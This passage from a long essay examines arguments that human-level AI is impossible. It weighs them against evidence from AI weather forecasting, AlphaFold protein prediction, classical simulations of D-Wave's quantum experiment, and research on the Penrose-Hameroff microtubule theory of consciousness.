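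The bias is also easy to learn. After *n* tosses of which *h* were heads, the probability that the next toss will land heads is

(*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, the estimated chance of heads is almost exactly 70%, and there is about a 95% chance that the coin's true bias is within three percentage points of that. A system trained on thousands of coins from the same machine would encounter no distribution shift when given another.

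Neural networks can learn to do this. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from both ergodic and non-ergodic sources. One of their illustrations has two separate sources of text, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. A reader can't be sure at the start which source a text comes from, but a few words may be enough to tell. In the experiments, the networks' errors at each position in a sequence approached the theoretical minimum as training went on. Riechers and colleagues limit their claims to new sequences from the training distribution, so their results do not show how well a network would cope with a real shift in the distribution.

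The coins are also relevant to a theorem about neural networks that people often cite in favour of AGI. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as required. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this doesn't mean training will find the right network. They add that the theorem assumes a stable function for the network to learn, and they doubt that non-ergodic systems have one. The coins do have one, because the formula (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is the same for all of them even though they behave differently.

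Non-ergodicity does cause problems when all the training data come from a single history. Someone who had tossed only the 70% coin might wrongly expect the next coin to behave the same way. There is only one human history to collect data from. But people have to learn from that history too, and it contains billions of lives, from which a learner can find out how much people and circumstances vary.

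Distribution shift can also happen in an ergodic system. If the weather repeated exactly the same yearly cycle forever, its average over one long history would equal its average over many histories that started on random dates, so it would be ergodic. A program trained only on July weather would still do badly in January.

Landgrebe and Smith write their condition for a shift as *D*₁ ∪ *D*₀ ≠ *D*₀, where *D*₀ is the training distribution and *D*₁ is the distribution in use. This notation treats distributions as sets, so, read literally, the condition holds whenever the system will meet cases that were not in its training data. Almost every useful system meets such cases. A program that has learned to add, for example, can correctly add two numbers it has never seen.

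The world changes in ways that training data cannot fully represent, which is a serious difficulty for machine learning. But a system will not necessarily fail because it has no guarantee that the future will resemble its training data. People have no such guarantee about their own past experience, and how well they manage depends on what stays the same. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can drive in Lyon because steering and braking work the same way, although the signs and the side of the road are different.

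### Perfect models and useful ones

According to Rapaport, the book's argument also assumes that engineers can achieve human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, a premise he considers unproven. He compares the argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and that no ladder is long enough.

Step 4 of the argument does not supply what is needed, because the word "model" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means an accurate description of a complex system, such as a brain. In step 4 it means the mathematical rules that a computer follows. A computer can do nothing without such rules, but they need not describe a complex system. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at about 20 degrees by turning the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. It does this without any description of how the air moves,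 even though the air is turbulent and turbulence is one of the book's examples of something nobody can model adequately.

Rapaport argues that an AGI does not have to be a perfect model of a human. The book says that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents overall could be safer than they are, even if it sometimes had accidents that a person would have avoided. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People's abilities vary, and a machine only has to come within the human range.

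Simon makes a similar point with hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a simulated brain need not match any particular person's, and it might not have to think exactly as humans do. The SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, could not reproduce the finest details of a human drummer's timing, but musicians still made music with it.

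Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever assumed AGI would require a perfect emulation. In their view, nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, not even that of a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem while looking for food. Yet they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and produce mostly correct syntax. In an earlier paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared such partial emulations to weather forecasts. Forecasts can be useful and can improve, so the comparison suggests that emulation is a matter of degree. Landgrebe and Smith do not calculate how good a partial model can become, so they have not shown that the limit lies below the human level.

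A partial model may even be better than a complete one. Rapaport cites the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that people and computers can think and act only because they ignore most of the world's detail. Spacecraft engineers also leave out a great deal of detail. Simon mentions that NASA changed the path of an asteroid 160 metres across and about 7 million miles away, even though many problems about bodies moving under gravity have no exact solution and are potentially chaotic.

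#### What "impossible" means

Landgrebe and Smith claim that modelling complex systems is impossible for reasons of mathematics alone, and give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. Rapaport thinks they have shown only that nobody currently knows a method. They do not derive a contradiction from the assumption that a machine matches a human, as Turing did from the assumption that a program could solve the halting problem.

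Instead, they go through existing mathematical methods and explain why each one fails. To rule out new methods, they appeal to the authority of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that even great physicists may fail to foresee new mathematics, just as hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus their descendants invented.

The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would violate well-tested laws of physics, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains produce general intelligence without violating any. People sometimes build things before they have the mathematics to analyse them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

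### How people cope without models

Landgrebe and Smith argue that although mathematics cannot model complex systems, people can live among them because the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence, and they think people have it because they are complex systems themselves and evolved among other complex systems.

This answer weakens their case. If a brain can deal with complex surroundings without a mathematical model of them, a machine might too. Their remaining claim is that machines cannot do whatever the brain does instead, because nobody can model the brain.

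Landgrebe and Smith support this claim with evidence from illness and intoxication. Disturbing part of the brain's activity can seriously impair its abilities, so they infer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work. The evidence shows that a brain depends on many of its own parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. Damaged feathers impair a bird's flight, for example, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. How much of the brain's detail matters to intelligence is a question for neuroscience.

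The book also contains a short argument that a program can model only a logic system, because the computer that runs it is a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A flat map can represent mountains, and a computer with predictable circuits can simulate a storm. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer does not become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. That is true, but they define AGI as a machine that copes with problems as well as people do, whatever kind of system it is.

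Simon also questions how well people cope. People don't cope with the weather, the stock market or an election if coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of it. Someone who can't predict next month's weather packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and few investors consistently do better than the market. If coping just means getting by as people do, it relies heavily on rules of thumb, which computers can follow. Landgrebe and Smith say they never argued from human coping in the form Simon criticises. Even so, his examples show that human performance is a lower standard than mastery of complex systems.

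The phrase "without any preparation" also needs qualifying. A driver who controls a skid for the first time has had driving lessons, years of moving around, and a nervous system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If none of this counts as preparation because the skid is new, then a machine's training should not count either when it faces a new problem. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at problems unlike anything in their training. Experiments can test this prediction, though Landgrebe and Smith distrust the benchmarks that seem to contradict it.

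### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Every possible result in the gamble and the coin example is known from the start, but new kinds of things keep appearing in living nature and human societies, so any list of possibilities may become out of date. The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base an argument against AGI on this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022).

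Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman begin with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer as it pursues its goals. These include the possible uses of an object. A screwdriver, a favourite example of Kauffman's, can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, and someone who knows one of them cannot simply deduce the next. They conclude that nobody can list every use in advance, and therefore that no algorithm can deal with new ones. They also argue that general intelligence requires finding new uses, that only organisms can do this, and that AGI is therefore out of reach for AI based on algorithms.

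They are probably right that nobody can write the list, but an algorithm can find a use without it. Suppose a robot has to keep a door open in a draught. It can push nearby objects under the door one at a time and check whether the door stays open. If the screwdriver works, the robot has found a use that its programmers never thought of. It needed a goal, some possible actions and a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

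In one sense, the robot's programmers can list every use of a screwdriver in advance, without knowing what the uses are. Suppose the robot has ten joints and can send each joint one of ten commands, ten times a second. There are then 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible one-minute sequences of commands, and anything the robot could do with a screwdriver in that time corresponds to at least one of them. No computer could search them all, so the robot needs some idea of which actions are worth trying, perhaps from what it has learned about the weight, shape and stiffness of objects. People need this too, and they also overlook useful possibilities.

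Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could object that the robot's designers chose its goal and its test of success, whereas organisms choose their own goals. This difference is important, but many cognitive tasks come with a goal, such as translating a letter or finding out why a patient has a fever. A machine can also set itself smaller goals to reach a larger one, as when a robot that has to carry boxes out of a room decides to wedge the door open first. The impossibility of listing an object's uses does not settle whether a machine could ever have goals of its own in the way an organism does.

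## Experiments with learned models of chaotic and intractable systems

Researchers have built models of weather, proteins and quantum matter that leave out most of the detail, and have measured how good these models can become. In each case, there are strong reasons to think that nobody can solve the problem exactly or in general.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The classical prediction horizon for weather is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

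Some simple numbers illustrate Lorenz's argument that the faster growth of small-scale errors sets a fixed limit. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest feature that instruments can detect extends the forecast by seven days. If the next halving adds only three and a half days, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

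*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this happens in the atmosphere. Tiny errors first grow around storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours two almost identical forecasts have completely different clouds. Waves in the air spread these differences, which grow until they affect weather patterns across the planet after about two weeks.

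Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has this limit. The evidence comes mainly from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of air, and the estimates vary. Selz and Craig found a limit of 12 to 13 days with the German model ICON, for one standard of accuracy. Other experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite suggest about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

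### How well AI systems forecast the weather

AI weather systems usually forecast with a neural network instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. The network then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

Some of these systems produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. *GenCast* (2023) compared one such system, Google DeepMind's GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leading forecasting organisation. GenCast's probability forecasts scored better on 97% of targets, even when all its forecasts started from a single estimate of the atmosphere. Each target was a combination of a quantity such as temperature, a height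 and a time ahead. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), a later system, FGN, beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%.

ECMWF has had its own AI system, AIFS, in regular operation alongside its physics-based one since February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed in July, and ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. ECMWF introduced a second version of both the original system and the ensemble in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

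Physics-based models still do better at some things. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, before any statistical correction, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted wind speed ten metres above the ground substantially better than AIFS at every lead time. AI systems also depend on physics-based models because they train on a record of past weather produced by such a model, which meteorologists continually correct with observations. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in 2026, it had to train AIFS further on data from the new version. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained AIFS worked better with the new data than the previous AIFS did.

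Record-breaking weather is a good test of distribution shift because it goes beyond anything in the local record. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models predicted such extremes better than AI systems did. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI ensembles predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most of the weather variables it considered.

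*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of score. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 42 degrees. A model that gives a single forecast and is trained to minimise average squared error will predict 38, so it will rarely predict a record. If the test includes only days on which a record fell, a model that often predicts records will look better, because its false alarms don't count. An ensemble avoids the problem by giving both possibilities.

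Before these systems existed, there were serious doubts that anyone could forecast weather from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain that such estimates assumed forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and look up what happened next. A neural network doesn't need a near-identical day, because it learns a general rule for how weather changes and can apply what it has learned about storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. Forty years of data were therefore enough for neural networks, though the estimate may have been right for the method it considered.

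### Forecasting without the butterfly effect

An AI system may forecast the weather well without reproducing the atmosphere's behaviour. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared ICON with Pangu-Weather, an AI system that had slightly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model. They ran each model five times, varying the starting conditions by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

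The differences grew extremely fast in ICON in the first few hours, as Lorenz's argument implies, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, at almost the same rate as much larger errors. After three days, the variance of the winds across Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about 100,000 times too small. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, more precise measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

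Yet both models' three-day forecasts were about equally accurate. Errors in today's measurements are large enough to grow directly into errors in large weather systems, so the butterfly effect usually makes little difference. Selz and Craig estimate that it would start to dominate if forecasters reduced the starting errors to 10–20% of their present size. Leaving out the butterfly effect also saves computation. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 processor-hours, while the most detailed ICON experiment took 1.3 million.

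Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI systems, including GenCast and the larger Aurora, and none reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In some, small errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise. In two of these, the noise disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics processors to ordinary processors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues found in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that newer ensemble systems also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

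Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI systems forecast well partly because they miss the butterfly effect. They studied a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slowly changing quantities and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow quantities, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. But only the networks trained on nearly complete data showed rapid error growth like the system's. The others seem to have learned the average effect of the fast quantities without the errors that come from tracking each one.

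Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four networks predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one repeatedly on its own output. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network did so for only 2.0 days, although its small errors grew more like those in a physics-based model. Part of the difference may simply be that the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so it has more chances to make mistakes.

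### A month of skill with the outcome known

Vonich and Hakim tried to find out how far ahead useful forecasts are possible in principle. They used GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, and 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error.

The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the forecasts to the following 32 days. These forecasts remained skilful for 27.5 days by a common standard for large-scale pressure patterns, and after 33 days they still matched the real patterns better than chance.

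Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather for the whole period to choose the starting conditions, so they weren't forecasting. They say the result shows that such starting conditions exist, and acknowledge that nobody knows how to find them in advance. Finding them through better measurement alone would be very hard. The adjusted forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. Small errors in GraphCast double roughly every day, so gaining those ten days would require starting errors about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times smaller, even if the model were perfect. Fits longer than two weeks also required such fine adjustments that Vonich and Hakim had to switch to more precise computer arithmetic.

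They suggest that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for about a month, since a model could follow it for that long from suitable starting conditions. Alternatively, the adjustments to those conditions may have partly cancelled GraphCast's own errors. When they put the adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This could be partly because Pangu-Weather cannot use all the adjusted quantities.

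In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. The forecasts improved about as much as they had from adjusting the starting conditions, so a better fit alone doesn't show whether the original error was in the starting conditions or in the model. They then adjusted both, and accepted changes to the starting conditions only if Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved too. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so some of the changes probably corrected errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere.

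The experiments don't refute Lorenz's argument, because GraphCast doesn't represent the small-scale motions that set his limit. They do weaken confidence in a fixed two-week limit on forecasting large-scale weather, but even if the limit were a month, forecasts couldn't extend beyond it.

### Folding proteins on a grid

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids because the shape largely determines what the protein does.

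Computer scientists have proved that this is hard in a simplified model. The model has only two kinds of amino acid, H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own point and consecutive ones next to each other. The best fold is the one with the most pairs of Hs that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain. The chain HPPH has no such pairs when it is straight, but bending it into a square makes the two Hs neighbours.

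Longer chains have far too many folds to check. On a flat grid, a chain of 11 amino acids has 44,100 possible folds, if rotations and mirror images count separately. In three dimensions, a chain of 100 has more than 10⁶⁶.

In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold in three dimensions is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for two dimensions. Berger and Leighton started from bin packing, the NP-hard problem of whether a set of items of various sizes fits into a given number of bins. They showed how to turn any such problem into a chain whose Hs can form a perfect cube if and only if the items fit. A fast method for folding every chain would therefore solve every bin-packing problem quickly.

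### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, competed in a blind test of protein structure prediction in 2020. The organisers provided the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. An ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

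This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they concern the worst case, which evolved proteins are not. Berger and Leighton's theorem covers every possible chain, including those that no organism could use. A protein that could reach its best shape only by solving a hard packing problem would probably get stuck in a wrong one. Cells couldn't rely on it, so natural selection would tend to eliminate it.

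AlphaFold also uses information that the theorem leaves out. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms, which are in effect the results of many evolutionary experiments on that protein family. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other.

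AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final structure. It doesn't simulate the folding process, or predict how long folding takes or what can go wrong.

AlphaFold's failures reflect these limits. In 2024, Josh Abramson and colleagues introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and reported several weaknesses. It sometimes predicts orderly structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. In one test, 4.4% of its predictions contained molecules with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. Certain proteins are open when alone and closed when bound to another molecule, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

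Proteins that switch between two folds are particularly difficult to predict. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They found both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that had probably been in the training data, but succeeded with only one of seven outside it. They concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures.

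A 2025 study by Matthew Masters and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the amino acids that hold a smaller molecule in place on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often still placed the molecule in its original position, even though the replacements had removed most of the forces that kept it there. These systems have learned a great deal about the proteins that evolution produced, but they are much less reliable on questions that depend on physics that isn't evident from those proteins.

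### The dispute over D-Wave's quantum simulation

Quantum matter is hard to simulate for a different reason, because the number of amplitudes grows exponentially with the size of the system. *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024) claimed that a D-Wave quantum processor could answer questions about magnetic materials that classical computers could not.

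The processor simulated spin glasses. These are collections of tiny magnets in which some pairs tend to point the same way and others tend to point opposite ways, so no arrangement suits every pair. The researchers changed the conditions quickly, which took the magnets through a quantum phase transition, and measured the patterns that formed. For small systems, the results agreed closely with highly accurate classical calculations. King and colleagues then estimated how the computing resources needed by classical methods would grow with system size. They concluded that neither tensor networks nor neural networks could match the processor's accuracy on larger systems in a reasonable time.

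Two groups challenged the claim in March 2025. Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, used a formula that gives an amplitude for any arrangement of the magnets. The simplest formula of this kind has one adjustable number for each pair of magnets, so 300 magnets need 44,850 numbers instead of 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes. A computer samples some of the arrangements and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the formula follows the quantum equations as closely as it can. They reported accuracy comparable to the quantum processor's, and the computation required grew only polynomially with the number of magnets.

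*Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) describes how the other group used tensor networks, which are linked tables of numbers, arranged in the same layout as the magnets. The method passes summaries between neighbouring tables until they are consistent, which avoids combining all the tables at once. The group reports that the method handled more than 300 qubits and that, for a process of fixed duration, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits.

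In a published comment (2025), D-Wave researchers accepted that the tensor networks had lower errors than the quantum processor in some cases, but replied that their experiment had covered a wider range of problems and measurements. Some of their spin glasses had far more connections than a two- or three-dimensional grid allows. D-Wave said in May 2026 that its result stood, and *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (2026) applied another classical method to the highly connected systems.

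Classical methods work best when the magnets are only weakly entangled or when a suitable formula is known. According to *Quantum Annealing* (2026), a review of the field, entanglement can grow rapidly when the magnets have many connections or the system is close to a phase transition, and accurate classical simulation then takes more and more computation. A method that works on one spin glass therefore may not work on another.

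Answers for large systems are also hard to check, because nobody can calculate them exactly. Researchers instead compare methods on small systems or test whether the results follow a known law. The tensor-network group, for example, checked how the patterns depended on the speed of the process. Such agreement is good evidence, but it can't confirm every detail.

### General theorems and particular systems

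No number of accurate predictions could refute the theorems. Only a fast method that finds the best fold for every possible chain would contradict the proofs about folding. AlphaFold has no guarantee for any chain, and its designers didn't claim one. Similarly, a classical simulation of one spin glass doesn't show whether a classical computer could efficiently simulate every quantum system.

The experiments count against inferring from such a theorem that machines must do badly on a particular system, as van Rooij and colleagues infer for human behaviour. In 1998, the same reasoning applied to Berger and Leighton's theorem would have implied that a system as accurate as AlphaFold was infeasible.

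Human behaviour may still be harder to learn than protein structures. AlphaFold's developers had a large collection of measured structures and a precise way to score each prediction, and weather forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened. Much of what people do well, such as calming a frightened child or choosing a research problem, has no comparable record or score.

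## Evidence from the study of brains

AlphaFold and the AI weather systems work despite leaving out most of the physics behind what they predict, because most of that physics has little effect on the answer. A machine might match human intelligence in the same way. This would be impossible if brains depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, and very hard if they depend on so much fine detail that a simpler model would not work.

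### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is not algorithmic, and he looked to quantum mechanics for a physical process that could explain it. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, until a measurement leaves it in one of them. Physicists call this change collapse and disagree about what causes it.

Penrose proposes that gravity does. A mass curves the space and time around it, so a mass in a superposition of two places would produce two different curvatures at once. He thinks this is unstable and lasts only for a time of about

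*t* = ℏ/*E*_G,

where *E*_G is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and with the difference between its two arrangements. A single electron could stay in a superposition practically for ever, while a larger mass would collapse sooner.

Stuart Hameroff suggested where in the brain this might happen. Neurons, like other cells, contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that serve as scaffolding and transport tracks. Their walls are made of the protein tubulin. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many tubulins together act as a quantum computer. When their joint state collapses, it produces a moment of consciousness and affects how neurons fire. Ma and Wang explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) that about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins would have to share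 one superposition for a collapse to occur every 25 milliseconds, which would match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. A few thousand neurons contain that many tubulins.

None of this would make the brain uncomputable, because a Turing machine with a source of random numbers can imitate both a quantum computer and random collapses, however slowly. Penrose must therefore also assume that the outcome of a collapse is neither random nor computable. The formula for *t* doesn't imply this, because it gives only the time of the collapse and is itself computable. Nobody has proposed an equation for the outcome, so there is nothing definite to test.

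Physicists have tested a version of gravitational collapse. In a model by Lajos Diósi, collapse jostles charged particles and makes them emit faint radiation. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and found less than the simplest form of the model predicts, which ruled out that form. The result doesn't rule out Penrose's own proposal, because the proposal doesn't specify how collapse happens in enough detail to predict the radiation.

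### Can quantum states last long enough?

A superposition lasts only until something in the surroundings carries away information about which state the system is in. The superposition is then lost for all practical purposes, a process called decoherence. Brains are warm and wet, so collisions that carry away this information happen constantly.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy a superposition in the brain. When a typical neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. One collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, so a single ion would stay in a superposition for only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.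 A superposition of a million ions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because a collision with any one of them reveals the state of them all.

Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought, speech and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so even this superposition would disappear at least ten billion times too soon to affect them. He concluded that the parts of the brain involved in cognition behave classically, and that ordinary neural-network simulations are not missing anything fundamental.

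In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that superpositions of firing and not firing are unlikely, but said that Orch OR doesn't need them. They objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule state. He considered a disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas in Orch OR the two positions of each atomic nucleus differ by only about the width of the nucleus, which is about ten million times less. A smaller separation makes less difference to the surroundings, so the superposition lasts longer. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula implies that quantum states last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

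The corrected figure is still at least 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suggested that energy from the cell's metabolism keeps the water around microtubules ordered, and that a gel of another protein, actin, extends this protection. They estimated that coherence could then last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, but nobody has shown that living neurons shield microtubules this way.

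Since 2014, Penrose and Hameroff have also considered much faster collapses, after about 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition doesn't have to last as long, but according to Ma and Wang it has to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one ten-thousandth of the brain's total. A superposition of that many molecules would be extremely fragile, for the same reason that a million ions lose their superposition sooner than one ion does.

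In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but they didn't think that Tegmark's calculations for particular cases ruled out every kind of quantum process in the brain.

### Experiments on microtubules

Recent experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules, though not the ones Orch OR needs. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) studied tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. They calculated that large, regular arrays of tryptophan should have superradiant states, in which many molecules emit light together and much faster than any would alone. They tested this with purified tubulin and microtubules from pig brains. After correcting for other amino acids, they found that tryptophan re-emitted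 about 11% of the light it absorbed in unassembled tubulin and between 16% and 20% in microtubules.

This is good evidence that the tryptophans act collectively. But the microtubules were in a solution, not a living brain, and the light came from a laboratory instrument. The experiment didn't test whether tubulin can be in two shapes at once or whether gravity causes collapse. Superradiance is also an example of a computable quantum effect. Babcock and colleagues predicted it with a computer, in one case for an array of 112,320 tryptophans.

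Supporters of Orch OR argue, for example in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, that anaesthetics remove consciousness while sparing other brain functions, so finding out where they act could reveal what consciousness depends on. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, and two anaesthetics shortened this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics also weaken the collective fluorescence, and whether stronger anaesthetics weaken it more.

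If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, timed how long eight rats breathing the anaesthetic isoflurane took to stop righting themselves. After an injection of the stabiliser epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. But all the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats might have become used to the gas. Four rats that never received the drug also came to take 69 seconds longer over a long series of sessions.

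Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance could explain only about 40 seconds of the 69-second difference. They took the average daily change between sessions two days apart, 2.5 seconds, and multiplied it by 16 days. But their 95% confidence interval for the daily change goes up to 14.5 seconds, which would add up to more than 200 seconds over 16 days, so tolerance could account for the whole difference.

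A 2025 study, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave mixed results. Epothilone D, a microtubule stabiliser closely related to the drug given to the rats, made mice easier to anaesthetise. Half of them lost the righting reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for untreated mice. Another stabiliser, paclitaxel, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, while vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had almost the same effect as epothilone D. If stabilising microtubules delayed anaesthesia, the two stabilisers should have acted in the same direction. Ma and Wang nevertheless count experiments with such drugs in mice as broadly replicating the rat result.

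Isoflurane also has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports that mice with a version of this receptor that doesn't respond to isoflurane are harder to anaesthetise. Even if microtubules are an important target, the explanation may be classical, since neurons rely on them for transport and structure.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, is more confident. Wiest, who worked on the rat experiment, also cites brain scans that seemed to detect quantum entanglement in conscious people. Ma and Wang found no independent replication of those scans, and a critic they cite thinks the brain's pulsing with each heartbeat could produce the same signal. Another review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, concludes that support for long-lived coherence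 in microtubules at body temperature "remains lacking".

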